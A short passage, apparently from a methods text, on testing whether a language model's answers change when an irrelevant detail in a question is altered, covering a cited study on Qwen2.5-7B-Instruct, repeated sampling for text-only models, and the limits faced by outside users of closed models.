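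Mishra and colleagues came closer to a direct test by giving Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems that differed only in an irrelevant detail. The same approach works on any model that reports probabilities. If a model returns only text, a practitioner can ask each version of a question many times and compare how often the answer changes, using the standard-error formula above to choose the number of repetitions. Outside users of a closed model can't fit a new last layer or track the loss on heavily weighted examples, because those checks require access to the model's parameters or its training.
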